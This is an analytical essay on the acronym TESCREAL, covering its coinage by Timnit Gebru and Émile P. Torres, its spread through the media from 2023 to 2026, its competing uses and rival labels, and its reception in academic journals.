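# The term TESCREAL: its spread and reception in the media and academia

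## What the acronym stands for and how it left Twitter in 2023

TESCREAL, pronounced "tess-cree-all", is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Two critics of the technology industry, Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres, introduced it publicly in early 2023. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) after Google fired her in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres, a former longtermist, is a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. They hold the seven movements responsible for the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. The word began as an abbreviation in an unpublished draft. It appeared in the Financial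 Times two months after Torres explained it on Twitter, and by then writers were already using it to mean different things.

### The seven movements and the bundle

Transhumanism is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. Its aims range from indefinitely long lives to new senses such as echolocation, as Ozy Brennan notes in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critique of the acronym. Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement of modern times, was a libertarian circle of the late 1980s and 1990s. Its official reading list included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, Torres says in Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025). Singularitarians place their hopes in the Singularity, a moment when technology, perhaps through self-improving AI, advances faster than people can follow. Modern cosmists look forward to humans merging with machines, settling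 the universe and eventually re-engineering space and time.

Rationalism here means the outlook of a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The community tries to train its members to reason better, and its outlook has little to do with Descartes. Effective Altruists use evidence and calculation to find where a person's money or career will do the most good. Longtermism, which came out of Effective Altruism, gives priority to the far future on the grounds that most of the people who could ever live would live then.

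Gebru and Torres call the seven ideologies "the TESCREAL bundle". In a Twitter thread on 13 March 2023, Torres gave four reasons for treating them as one: they descend from eugenics, their memberships overlap, they share a vision of the future, and they have shaped the leading AI companies. Torres explained the argument in more detail that June in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, an essay for the online magazine Truthdig.

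TESCREAL's link to eugenics comes through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres distinguishes an older eugenics, which tried to influence who had children, from a newer one that relies on genetic engineering and other technologies. In Torres's account, modern transhumanism adopted the newer methods and raised the goal from improving the human stock to creating a new, posthuman species.

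Torres's standard example of the overlap in membership is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement, expects the Singularity, helped to found longtermism, and ran an Oxford institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movements' shared vision of the future is one of abundance, immortality and trillions of people spread among the stars, many of them digital. Torres finds this vision among both doomers, who expect advanced AI to destroy humanity unless development slows, and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. Torres links the movements to AI companies through people and money, citing for instance Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind who also co-founded two organisations concerned with human extinction. In the Truthdig essay, Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit,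 and claims only that profit is not the whole explanation.

These reasons do not apply equally to all seven movements. Bostrom's career is good evidence that one man could move through nearly the whole list, but much weaker evidence about somebody who gives a tenth of a salary to buy mosquito nets and has never heard of the Extropians. In a public conversation with Torres in July 2023, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that the "REAL" part of the acronym need not be transhumanist, and suggested that all seven movements shared an urge to maximise some kind of utility. Torres agreed that utilitarianism had been hugely influential, but added that one can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Neither of them named a doctrine that every adherent must hold, so their claim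 rests on the movements' shared history and the connections between their members. Torres compares the movements to suburban sprawl, where towns have grown into one another until nobody can find the borders.

### Why the authors wanted a word

In December 2022 Gebru still named only effective altruism as her target. Her Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) argued that the movement, based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety. Around the same time she approached Torres about a paper on how eugenic thought had influenced the pursuit of AGI.

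Each new figure in the draft required a list of the movements he belonged to, the institute he had worked at, and who had funded it. Gebru recalled at the Truthdig event that it had become "just kind of impossible to get to the point". The acronym replaced the list, and its letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared over three and a half decades. This is also why it includes Extropianism, although Torres regards that movement as mostly defunct.

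The acronym came with two further words, "TESCREALism" for the worldview that the seven supposedly share and "TESCREAList" for a person who holds it. A noun ending in "-ism" implies a theory of what the listed items have in common, whereas one can write "NATO" without any theory of what its members share. A noun for persons also encourages readers to classify people. Both words were in use before anyone outside the authors' circle could read the argument for them.

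Accounts differ on who coined the term. In the Truthdig essay, Torres writes "I coined the term", referring to a paper written with Gebru, and "I proposed the acronym". The podcast Theory of Change also credits Torres alone. DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page on the site of Gebru's institute, credits both Torres and Gebru, as does Data & Society's *Émile P. Torres*, a biographical page. The accounts could both be true if Torres devised the acronym and the two then adopted it for their joint paper, and Gebru does not seem to have disputed Torres's account. The difference matters mainly because many readers learned the word from Gebru and assumed she had coined it.

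### Seven months, from late 2022 to June 2023

Gebru presented the argument publicly before the acronym became public. In February 2023 she spoke on "Eugenics and the Promise of Utopia through AGI" at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. On 15 February she made the same case to about 150 people at Stanford. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Utopia for Whom?’* (2023), she traced AGI to first-wave eugenics, said that both invoke utopia and apocalypse, and called transhumanism discriminatory because it requires deciding what an enhanced human is like. The article mentions transhumanism but none of the other six ideologies in the acronym, and it does not use the word TESCREAL.

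Torres's thread of 13 March is the earliest use with a firm date. Gebru may have posted the word earlier, and she posted it often afterwards while continuing to lecture. *A Discussion of AI, Eugenics, and Their Risky Futures* (Ellingwood, 2023) records a talk she gave at Middlebury College on 24 April. By then, the talk's title had the wording that later became the paper's subtitle.

The press picked up the term within about a fortnight. On 27 April Business Insider ran a long profile of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which Melia Russell and Julia Black included Gebru and Torres's criticism. On 1 May Dave Troy devoted a column to the acronym in The Washington Spectator. On 10 May Anjana Ahuja wrote in the Financial Times that the beliefs of technology's leading figures needed examining. Her article was the word's first appearance in a newspaper of that standing. VentureBeat, a technology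 news site, had also used the term by the middle of June, since Torres lists it with the others. It is unclear which article Torres meant, as Sharon Goldman's VentureBeat piece on Elon Musk's company xAI, in which critics connect AI laboratories with the bundle, came out only on 24 July.

Meanwhile, the word spread further on social media, where its tone changed. In late May the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, published an essay on how AI systems might go "rogue". Gebru responded that he had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", pointing to the essay's subject and its citations of Bostrom. She then brought up Bostrom's racist email from the 1990s and the racism she sees at the foundation of the field. One reader of the thread looked up the acronym and expressed thanks for a "super handy way to sum up the Silicon Valley tech elite", applying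 the name for seven sets of ideas to a class of people. On 24 May, People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) quoted Gebru's post and spelled out the acronym.

On 12 June, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a left-wing transhumanist think tank, attacked the idea of the bundle as a conspiracy theory. On 15 June, Torres published a full explanation of the term as the second part of a Truthdig series on eugenics. Torres opens by telling readers that they may have seen this "strange word" over the past few months.

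TESCREAL reached the press before it was defined in an academic paper, the reverse of the usual academic order. That paper appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024, about a year after the Business Insider profile. Through the spring of 2023, journalists and critics who wanted to know what the term meant had to rely on Gebru and Torres themselves, a Twitter thread and some recorded talks. The list of movements was not quite settled either. At the July event, Gebru wondered aloud whether it should include effective accelerationism, a pro-technology movement then gaining followers online, and Torres joked that the acronym might have to "get even clunkier".

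### Dave Troy and the letter C

Seven weeks later, Dave Troy's column *Understanding TESCREAL* expanded the acronym correctly and credited Gebru and Torres, but it explained the C as a different cosmism. Troy describes the ideas of Nikolai Fyodorov, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Vladimir Vernadsky, Russian thinkers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries who wrote about space travel, the resurrection of the dead and a "noosphere", a kind of global brain. *Cosmism and Afrofuturism* (2022) calls Fyodorov, a provincial librarian who died in 1903, "previously forgotten" and attributes the recent international interest in his followers to the films of the artist Anton Vidokle.

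Troy takes the C to mean Russian cosmism, which lets him connect TESCREAL to the Kremlin. Marlène Laruelle, a leading scholar of Russian nationalism, devotes the first chapter of a book on that subject to cosmism. Vladimir Putin's chief of staff, Anton Vaino, has absorbed Vernadsky's idea of the noosphere, and Troy says Tsiolkovsky deeply influenced Musk. Troy then turns to Eurasianism, the doctrine that Russia leads its own civilisation in opposition to the Atlantic West. He finds it difficult not to see the TESCREAL ideologies as "integral to the Eurasianist worldview", and recommends considering their alignment with "Putin's agenda" when judging them.

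The cosmist Torres and Gebru had in mind was Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher and former Extropian who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that she had not known what cosmism was until she and Torres read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007. That reading led them to include the C in the acronym. Torres acknowledged at the same event that cosmism goes back to the Russians, but said that the paper was "really focused on the modern form". The published paper uses the term "(modern) cosmism".

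Tracing the C, for cosmism, back to its Russian source does not establish Troy's political conclusion. Vaino's reading is evidence about the Kremlin, but not about why OpenAI wants AGI. Of the links in the column, only the one from Tsiolkovsky to Musk connects a Russian cosmist with an American technologist, and an interest in rockets does not imply an interest in Eurasian civilisation. The other six movements grew up mainly in California and Oxford, and listing them with cosmism does not make them Eurasianist.

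The rest of the column also departs from Torres's account. Troy defines rationalism as the old philosophical position that reason is the basis of knowledge, and traces LessWrong back to it. He gives one sentence to eugenics, the first of Torres's four reasons, noting that some people see a resemblance and others reject the charge. He describes the TESCREAL camp as chiefly alarmists about AI and does not mention the accelerationists, whom Torres puts beside them. Most important, Torres built the bundle to explain the race for AGI, whereas Troy uses it to explain why Silicon Valley has moved to the right. He explains that he had noticed these overlaps independently over several years, and that the acronym gave him "a shorthand" for a theory he already held. He admits that such a bundle might seem "dangerously reductive" but uses it anyway.

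Gebru and Torres later appeared on Troy's podcast. The notes to that episode, *Understanding TESCREAL with Dr. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres*, still connect the acronym with Russian Cosmism.

### Four things people do with the word

Troy, Gebru's reader and the reporter who quoted her post all used the acronym TESCREAL, but in different ways. This section distinguishes four uses, illustrated with invented sentences.

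In reporting use, the writer attributes the word to someone else, as in "The two researchers blame the company's plans on what they call the TESCREAL bundle." That sentence can be true even if no such bundle exists. People of Color in Tech mostly used the word this way. Its headline attributes the charge to "AI ethicists", and the article names Gebru and Torres.

In explanatory use, writers use the term in their own voice as a category that explains what people or companies do, as in "The fund backs brain-uploading firms because its partners are steeped in TESCREALism." Writers who use it this way accept the theory and should give evidence for it. Troy's column is explanatory, and so is the Truthdig essay, according to which little in current AI makes sense outside the TESCREAL framework.

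As an epithet, the word is used mainly to condemn, as in "Don't let that TESCREAL crowd anywhere near a school." A rough test is whether a general insult could replace it without losing any information. Gebru's post about Bengio is a borderline case, because she gives reasons for the classification and plainly means it as a disgrace.

Some of the people the term was meant to criticise use it to describe themselves, in earnest or as a joke, as in "TESCREAList, father of two, long on fusion." By June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen had already had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

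## How newspapers, magazines and policy writers have used the word

In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", a long series of declarations, many beginning "We believe". He treats markets and technology as the cure for every material problem and calls preventable deaths caused by delaying AI a form of murder. The manifesto made the TESCREAL bundle easier to write about, because critics could now quote Andreessen's own statement of his beliefs instead of inferring an ideology from the careers of people like Bostrom. Over the next three years, writers used TESCREAL to explain the manifesto, then the boardroom crisis at OpenAI, then Silicon Valley's support for Donald Trump.

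### Andreessen's manifesto

Jag Bhalla and Nathan J. Robinson attack Andreessen in *‘Techno-Optimism’ is Not Something You Should Believe In* (2023), published in the American left-wing magazine Current Affairs. Near the end, they attribute the acronym to Torres and Gebru, but in the same sentence they call Andreessen's manifesto a "perfect example" of the bundle. They then warn in their own voice about billionaires who believe such things. They therefore credit the word to others but apply it to Andreessen on their own judgement.

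The term fits Andreessen imperfectly. He invokes the Law of Accelerating Returns, a favourite idea of singularitarians, looks forward to people settling other planets, and borrows an Italian fascist's language about technological supermen. All of this fits the ideologies behind the acronym's first four letters. But he also argues that people do things for others out of love, money or force, that love does not scale, and that society should therefore stick with money. That argument is hard to reconcile with Effective Altruism, which asks people to give money to strangers.

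Bhalla and Robinson's main complaint against Andreessen is economic. By their figures, the richest tenth of the world's people took 24 per cent of the growth in personal income between 2009 and 2019, while the poorest tenth took 0.07 per cent. Their paragraph on TESCREAL does not go through the letters one by one, and their case against Andreessen does not depend on it.

### The OpenAI board crisis

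On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, who returned as chief executive within days. Many commentators saw the dispute as a fight between doomers on the board and accelerationists in the company. Business Insider and Le Monde were among the outlets that mentioned the TESCREAL bundle in their coverage. Le Monde ran a column on 30 November under a headline saying that the "doomers" had lost a battle. The column reported the larger theory as Gebru's, and quoted her description of the quarrel as one within a secular religion that sells both utopia and apocalypse.

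Ethan Zuckerman, an American media scholar, used the term in a column for Prospect in January 2024. He explains that Gebru and Torres coined it to criticise ideas they consider deeply problematic, and says he uses it "in the same spirit". He argues that readers who don't understand TESCREAL will find the debate at OpenAI esoteric, "if not entirely insane". He describes the acronym as a compact intellectual history, and shows how both sides could believe that the lives of countless future people depended on them. Zuckerman uses the term to explain the debate, and is unusually open about the hostility that comes with it.

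His account helps explain why people argued about human extinction in a company boardroom, but it is much less helpful in explaining Altman's dismissal. If both sides drew on the same beliefs, those beliefs cannot explain why they fell out or why Altman won. The board said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, a complaint that directors also make at companies where these beliefs play no part.

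Zuckerman then turns from the boardroom to a subject closer to his own work, the text from which AI models learn. He cites a Washington Post analysis that found a strong bias towards American and British sources in one large training collection, and he wants developers to add knowledge from the global south. This concern does not depend on whether anyone at OpenAI is influenced by cosmism. Gebru's institute, DAIR, recommends the column on its page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, and quotes the passage about whose worldview gets into ChatGPT.

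### Charles Stross and his critics

The British science-fiction novelist Charles Stross uses TESCREAL to describe the outlook of a generation of tycoons, whereas Torres had described seven movements with overlapping memberships. In *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, an opinion article published in Scientific American in December 2023, Stross credits Gebru and Torres with naming the ideology and then uses the term in his own voice. He writes about Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Peter Thiel, Mark Zuckerberg and Andreessen. In a speech on the same theme, excerpted in the blog post *…ever wonder why the 21st century feels like we’re living*, he calls TESCREAL a political ideology common among Silicon Valley billionaires "of a certain age".

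Stross traces that outlook to the books they read as teenagers. He says two magazine editors shaped American science fiction. Hugo Gernsback, who launched *Amazing Stories* in 1926, mixed dreams of capitalist success with faith in technical fixes and a taste for frontier colonialism. John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding Science Fiction* from 1937 to 1971, was by Stross's account racist, sexist and a red-baiter. Stross adds that eugenics pervaded the genre until the 1980s. Torres traces the route from eugenics to AGI through Julian Huxley and the transhumanists, whereas Stross traces it through pulp magazines. Both accounts could be true, but they need separate evidence.

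Like Troy, Stross takes the C to mean Russian cosmism, which he calls science fiction's weirdest contribution to TESCREAL. He writes that Effective Altruism and longtermism discount present suffering in favour of a better future centuries away. That describes some longtermists, but not Effective Altruists who help the poor today.

Stross's evidence that reading science fiction shaped these men is weak. Thiel told The Atlantic that he wanted to be immortal like Tolkien's elves, and Musk lands rockets on barges named after ships in Iain M. Banks's novels. But Banks wrote about a socialist utopia, as Stross notes, and Musk borrowed the names without adopting the socialism. This suggests that readers do not reliably absorb the politics of the science fiction they read.

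The economics blogger Noah Smith made a similar objection in *In defense of science fiction*. He suspects that right-wing billionaires simply like novels that agree with them, rather than getting their politics from right-wing novels, since anyone who reads widely will find writers with politics as different as Ursula Le Guin's and Robert Heinlein's. He also finds two incompatible complaints in Stross's article. One, taken from a well-known joke about a company that builds the "Torment Nexus" after an author invents it as a warning, implies that billionaires misunderstand what they read. The other, about Gernsback and Campbell, implies that they understand it perfectly. Smith's essay includes the acronym only in a quotation from Stross, and he neither adopts nor disputes it.

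James Pethokoukis, of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied to Stross on 6 January 2024 under the headline "Billionaires Dreaming Of a Sci-Fi Future Is a Good Thing". He argued that the men Stross criticises have done a great deal to advance society. He also defended Andreessen in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, where he denied that the manifesto is a utopian project and called the charge of blind faith in markets "cartoonish". These arguments don't settle whether TESCREAL describes what the billionaires believe. Stross makes a claim about where their ambitions came from, while Pethokoukis makes one about what they have achieved, and both could be true.

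### From AI companies to the Trump campaign

By 2024 the word had reached publications with very different readers. In February Gil Durán, a journalist and former Democratic political adviser, wrote in The New Republic about wealthy technologists who wanted to push San Francisco to the right. He listed TESCREAL alongside "authoritarian technocracy" and "techno-optimism" as phrases then in use, none of them yet standard, for a new ideology in the tech industry.

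MIT Technology Review used the word both ways in July, when it published Will Douglas Heaven's long article "What is AI?". Its newsletter said, without attribution, that TESCREALists expect AGI to solve the world's problems and improve humanity itself. It attributed the more damaging claim, the connection with eugenics, to Gebru and Torres. A journalist can take this middle course when the beliefs are easy to document and their origins are disputed, but it still assumes that TESCREALists exist as a distinct kind of person.

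The French satirical weekly Charlie Hebdo used the term less cautiously. The headline of Lorraine Redaud's article of 2 August 2024 translates as "TESCREAL, the futurist ideology spreading among Silicon Valley's elites", and she placed Altman and other executives among its supporters. The article's use of the term is explanatory from the headline onward, and the headline presents the seven movements as a single ideology that is spreading.

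The word also appeared in coverage of the 2024 US presidential election. In May 2023, well before most of the donors had declared themselves, Troy had used TESCREAL to explain Silicon Valley's move to the right. In August 2024 Benjamin Svetkey of The Hollywood Reporter linked the bundle with Thiel and other technology executives on Trump's side, who he said wanted to be rid of the regulators blocking their way to a technological paradise. In October Filip Biały made the argument on The Loop, the blog of the European Consortium for Political Research, under a headline that called Trump and J. D. Vance "a transhumanist ticket". The Canadian broadcaster CBC followed on 28 January 2025, eight days after Trump's inauguration. Its headline called the promise of a techno-utopian future "dangerous", using quotation marks to attribute the judgement to critics.

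Gebru and Torres have connected Trump's campaign and second presidency with TESCREAL ideals, largely because of his alliance with Musk. Musk is their best example, since in August 2022 he called William MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* a close match for his own philosophy, and he later became Trump's most prominent backer in the industry. But TESCREAL beliefs cannot by themselves explain the industry's wider shift toward Trump, because they stayed much the same and were already circulating in Silicon Valley when most of the industry's political money went to Democrats. Dustin Moskovitz, the largest funder of Effective Altruism, was still giving to Democrats in 2024. Svetkey's article describes a simpler motive, the wish for less regulation, which investors can have whether or not they hold any views about digital people.

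### A Catholic writer takes up the word

On 15 October 2026 the word appeared in Crisis Magazine, a conservative Catholic publication with politics far from those of Gebru and Torres, who coined it. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026) begins by asking why people like Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, work so hard on something they say could end the world. Eric Sammons answers with the single word TESCREAL. He credits Gebru and Torres and acknowledges that most of the people they classify reject the label as polemical, but decides that "the label fits".

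Sammons objects on theological grounds, whereas Gebru and Torres object to racism, ableism and the concentration of power. He sees a counterfeit religion, "an ape of Catholicism", whose followers do not expect an afterlife and so try to build heaven on earth, with technology as the saviour. He also thinks they no longer understand what a human being is, which he believes is obvious to nearly every established faith. Stross, a left-wing author, had also called TESCREAL a theological programme. The comparison with religion appeals to secular critics because it makes the beliefs look irrational, while Sammons favours it because it presents them as a rival to Catholicism.

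Sammons oversimplifies by treating the seven movements as a single creed. He says "TESCREAL believers" share a common enemy in entropy, the tendency of things to decay, but that is an Extropian theme. He also says that a strict longtermist sees no moral difference between a baby crawling nearby and a potential person a thousand years away. Some philosophers defend views close to that one, but Brennan had already pointed out, in reply to Torres, that repugnant thought experiments are common throughout analytic ethics. Sammons opens with the puzzle of why people who fear AGI would build it. Many of them give a reason unrelated to the seven movements, which is that they believe AGI is coming anyway and would rather that careful people built it first. They may be deceiving themselves, but Sammons would have to show that before he could replace their explanation with the acronym.

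### Policy writers

Concern about the ideology reached policy readers without the acronym. *AI Risks* (Schneier and Sanders, 2023), an essay first published in The New York Times, does not use the word TESCREAL, though it appeared seven months after Torres's Twitter thread. It sorts participants in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. The doomsayers include people inspired by Effective Altruism and "long-term-ism", and the essay warns that a dogmatic believer would sacrifice people alive now to prevent a prophesied extinction. It counts Gebru among the reformers and says Google dismissed her.

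Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, had a practical reason not to use the term TESCREAL. They wanted lawmakers to recognise the interests behind competing demands for regulation, so they needed to separate the camps. The camp they call "warriors" talks about competition with China and national security, and some of its members want AI built faster. A single name for doomers and accelerationists would have hidden an important difference when one camp asks a legislature for restrictions and the other asks for none.

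In May 2024, Hendrix (2024) introduced a podcast for Tech Policy Press, an American site on technology and democracy, about the special issue of First Monday that carried Gebru and Torres's paper. His list of the issue's themes includes "the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", which is half of the paper's subtitle, but not the acronym TESCREAL from its title.

Nathalie Maréchal used the word itself on the same site in September 2026. Her article, *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), spells out all seven names and attributes the bundle to Gebru and Torres. She wants policy specialists in Washington and Brussels to take the beliefs seriously. She admits that until 2025 she also thought them too outlandish to be worth her time, and says she changed her mind because of the power involved. Her opening example is SpaceX's stock-market flotation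 in June 2026, which briefly made Musk a trillionaire and which the company promoted partly on the prospect of AGI. Maréchal treats that prospect as speculative hype resting on a cult's beliefs. These two charges need separate evidence, because people can expect a technology for strange reasons and still be right that it is coming.

She introduces the acronym and then stops using it. Colleagues in civil society had told her that it put them off, and she replies, "fine, we can use different terms". She calls the whole worldview "technofascism" and divides it into the "AI Cult", which includes TESCREAL, and the "Dark Enlightenment", an anti-democratic school of thought that grew up online. So by 2026 a writer sympathetic to Gebru and Torres needed a second name for the politics that Troy had tried to include under TESCREAL.

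### Rival names for the same target

Maréchal mentions two of the alternatives, which she found in a newsletter where Torres answers people sceptical of the acronym. One is "The Mindset", a phrase used by the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. In his book *Survival of the Richest* (2022), published before TESCREAL was known, it describes the belief of very rich men that money and technology will let them escape disasters they have helped to cause. The phrase refers to a wish to get away from other people, and it covers a billionaire with a bunker even if he has never read any philosophy, but it does not cover a modestly paid AI researcher in Oxford who has.

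Adam Becker, an astrophysicist and science writer, prefers the phrase "the ideology of technological salvation". The phrase identifies a single error, the belief that technology can rescue us from political and social problems, and a critic can use it without first proving that the ideology descends from eugenics. Yeager reviewed Becker's book *More Everything Forever* for Science News in *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed — and dangerous*, and finds him convincing that machines will not solve global warming, inequality or the threat of nuclear war. Becker's phrase is easier to understand than TESCREAL, but it is broad enough to include many ordinary optimists.

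The other two names are political. "Tech Right", which readers associate with the commentator Richard Hanania, places technologists within American conservatism. It separates Andreessen from Effective Altruism's Democratic donors, whom TESCREAL groups with him. Members of the group can also accept the name without embarrassment.

Gil Durán chose the name "Nerd Reich" for his newsletter and then for a book in 2026. At a public event in New York that September, transcribed in *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026), he described his subject as a cult of apocalyptic billionaires who believe it is their destiny to end democracy and the nation state. He said their weapons are cryptocurrency and AI. No letter of TESCREAL stands for cryptocurrency or for hostility to elections. "Nerd Reich", however, leaves out the people in the TESCREAL bundle who don't oppose democracy, and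 the name itself makes an accusation.

"Nerd Reich" has the best evidence of reaching a wide public. Durán's book was on the New York Times bestseller list and still climbing on the night of the event, which sold out. Sales don't show how widely people use a book's title, however, and no bestseller has helped to spread TESCREAL. The term has appeared in Scientific American, Le Monde and the Financial Times, but Maréchal still spelled out the acronym for technology-policy specialists in September 2026, and a month later Sammons told his readers that they had probably never heard of it.

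## How scholars have used and cited the word

Gebru and Torres's paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", came out on 14 April 2024. Journalists and a few academics had already been using the term "TESCREAL" for a year. The paper gave later scholars a text to cite, and its argument took a somewhat different form from the one in Torres's Twitter thread.

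### The paper in First Monday

Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in "Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power", a special issue of First Monday, a free, peer-reviewed online journal about the internet. According to its *About the Journal*, First Monday had published 2,317 papers between its launch in May 1996 and the spring of 2024, and had never charged authors a fee.

Internet researchers were fond of *First Monday*, the journal that published the TESCREAL paper. When news of its closure reached their mailing list in February 2026, Kruse (2026), in *First Monday shutting down after 30 years*, offered to help save it and praised it as a place to send undergraduates for accessible, high-quality research. OE Global's *Monday Connect* gave the date of the last issue as the first Monday of May 2026, the journal's thirtieth anniversary. Frantsvåg, in *Reflections on the demise of First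 Monday*, counts 367 issues and describes the journal's focus as the internet and what happens around it. The TESCREAL paper's main claim, that a set of ideas descends from eugenics, falls outside that focus. Its publication shows that a respected journal in internet studies found the argument worth printing, but not whether historians of eugenics accept it.

Gebru and Torres ask which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. In the abstract on DAIR's page, they argue that "the normative framework that motivates much of this goal" comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the older eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people working towards AGI, and that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power. They add that talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps these people evade accountability.

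Anuja Jaiswal, a human rights consultant, summarised the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in January 2025. She says it draws on three kinds of evidence: writings by leading figures in the AGI movement, investigative reporting on the financial links between organisations, and earlier scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism. She also lists four properties that Gebru and Torres say the movements share. Three broadly match the reasons Torres gave on Twitter in March 2023. The fourth is discriminatory attitudes, and as evidence the paper cites offensive statements by prominent members, their support for Charles Murray (an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence), and a general preoccupation with IQ.

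With this addition, a critic who rejects the line of descent from Julian Huxley to OpenAI must still answer the quotations, which are recent and come from living people. But remarks by a few well-known men are weak evidence about thousands of less well-known members. Gebru and Torres partly allow for this by accepting that some people involved in the race do not share the TESCREAList ideologies they say drive it. An engineer who has never heard of the Extropians is therefore not a counterexample. However, this concession also makes the theory harder to test, because it leaves open how many believers a company would need, and in which positions, before the ideology could explain what the company does.

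In the second half of the paper, Gebru and Torres make an engineering argument that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because it has no defined purpose and so nobody can design tests that establish what it should and should not do. They urge researchers to build well-defined systems instead. This argument does not depend on any connection between transhumanism and eugenics, so a computer scientist can cite the paper for it without being interested in the acronym.

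### What a citation count would show

No dated count of citations to the TESCREAL paper is available here. Even an exact figure would need careful interpretation, because indexes count citations differently. Rankless' *Timnit Gebru*, a profile based on data from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, credited Gebru with 820 "indexed" citations across six papers in October 2025. By March 2026, Rankless gave 370 for six papers, along with a second total of about 11,500 citations for 40 papers. Citations are not withdrawn on that scale in five months, so the fall must come from a change in the records or the method. The site defines an indexed citation as one from a paper that other papers have cited in turn, which excludes much recent work. Both profiles also list human mobility as one of Gebru's recurrent topics, although she is far better known for her work on bias in AI. These totals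 are for Gebru as an author and don't show how often the TESCREAL paper has been cited.

A count of citations to the paper also gives a passing mention in a list of references the same weight as a chapter-long endorsement or an attack. It misses anyone who used the word without citing the paper, including all the scholars who used it before the paper was published.

### Scholars who used the word before the paper appeared

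Neşe Devenot's "TESCREAL hallucinations: Psychedelic and AI hype as inequality engines" appeared in the Journal of Psychedelic Studies on 29 December 2023, four months before Gebru and Torres put the acronym in a title. Devenot argues that the psychedelics industry, which promotes drugs such as psilocybin as treatments for mental illness, benefits financial and technological elites and increases inequality. Devenot attributes this to an elitist worldview common in Silicon Valley, and writes that the "backbone of this worldview is the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies". Devenot thus uses the term as an explanation, and extends the theory from AGI to an industry that Torres had not set out to explain.

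Drug companies profit from exaggerating the benefits of what they sell, so Devenot needs evidence that something more than profit is behind the claims made for psychedelics. Devenot compares them with SSRIs, the class of antidepressants that includes Prozac. Drug companies oversold those too, but Devenot finds nothing in the SSRI campaigns like the utopian and quasi-religious hopes that people attach to psychedelics. The difference is real and profit alone does not explain it, but there is an older explanation than TESCREAL. Enthusiasts were making religious and utopian claims for LSD in the 1960s, long before the Extropians organised.

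Gina Helfrich used the term in a March 2024 article in the journal AI and Ethics, which argues that researchers should reject the phrase "frontier AI" because such terminology does harm. Companies and governments apply that phrase to the most capable models. Helfrich connects the discussion of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, with people Gebru and Torres place in the TESCREAL bundle, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky. TESCREAL is also a loaded term, though a loaded term can be accurate, and Helfrich's use of it makes the case against "frontier AI" more persuasive to readers who already accept the case for TESCREAL.

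The third early user was the philosopher Yogi Hale Hendlin, in the April 2024 issue of Biosemiotics, a journal about signs and meaning in living things. In a review of Michael Marder's book *Dump Philosophy*, Hendlin described TESCREALists as people who overlook the human causes of social problems and then over-engineer the solutions, losing sight of the context in which the problems arose. That complaint also fits many planners and engineers who have no connection with any of the seven movements. Hendlin uses the word for people who have a technical fix for everything, and "technocrat" would have worked almost as well.

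Devenot, Helfrich and Hendlin work on different subjects and share little except a critical view of the technology industry. All three used the word as a category of their own, either before reviewers had approved the paper meant to establish it or while that paper was awaiting publication. Journalists, too, used the word to explain things before the full argument was published.

### Scholars who used it afterwards

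Alexander Thomas discusses the acronym in "Systemic Dehumanization", a chapter of *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism* (Bristol University Press, 2024). One would most expect to find the term in work on transhumanism, which supplies both its first letter and its alleged link to eugenics. The book's subtitle refers to "advanced capitalism", the most obvious alternative to TESCREAL as an explanation of why companies want AGI.

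Jaiswal's summary mostly reports the theory, repeatedly attributing its claims to "the authors" without assessing whether they are true. She departs from neutrality when she calls the link between AGI and eugenics "disturbing", and when she says in her closing comments that the paper "unravels" the ideologies behind the debate, which assumes that those ideologies are in fact behind it.

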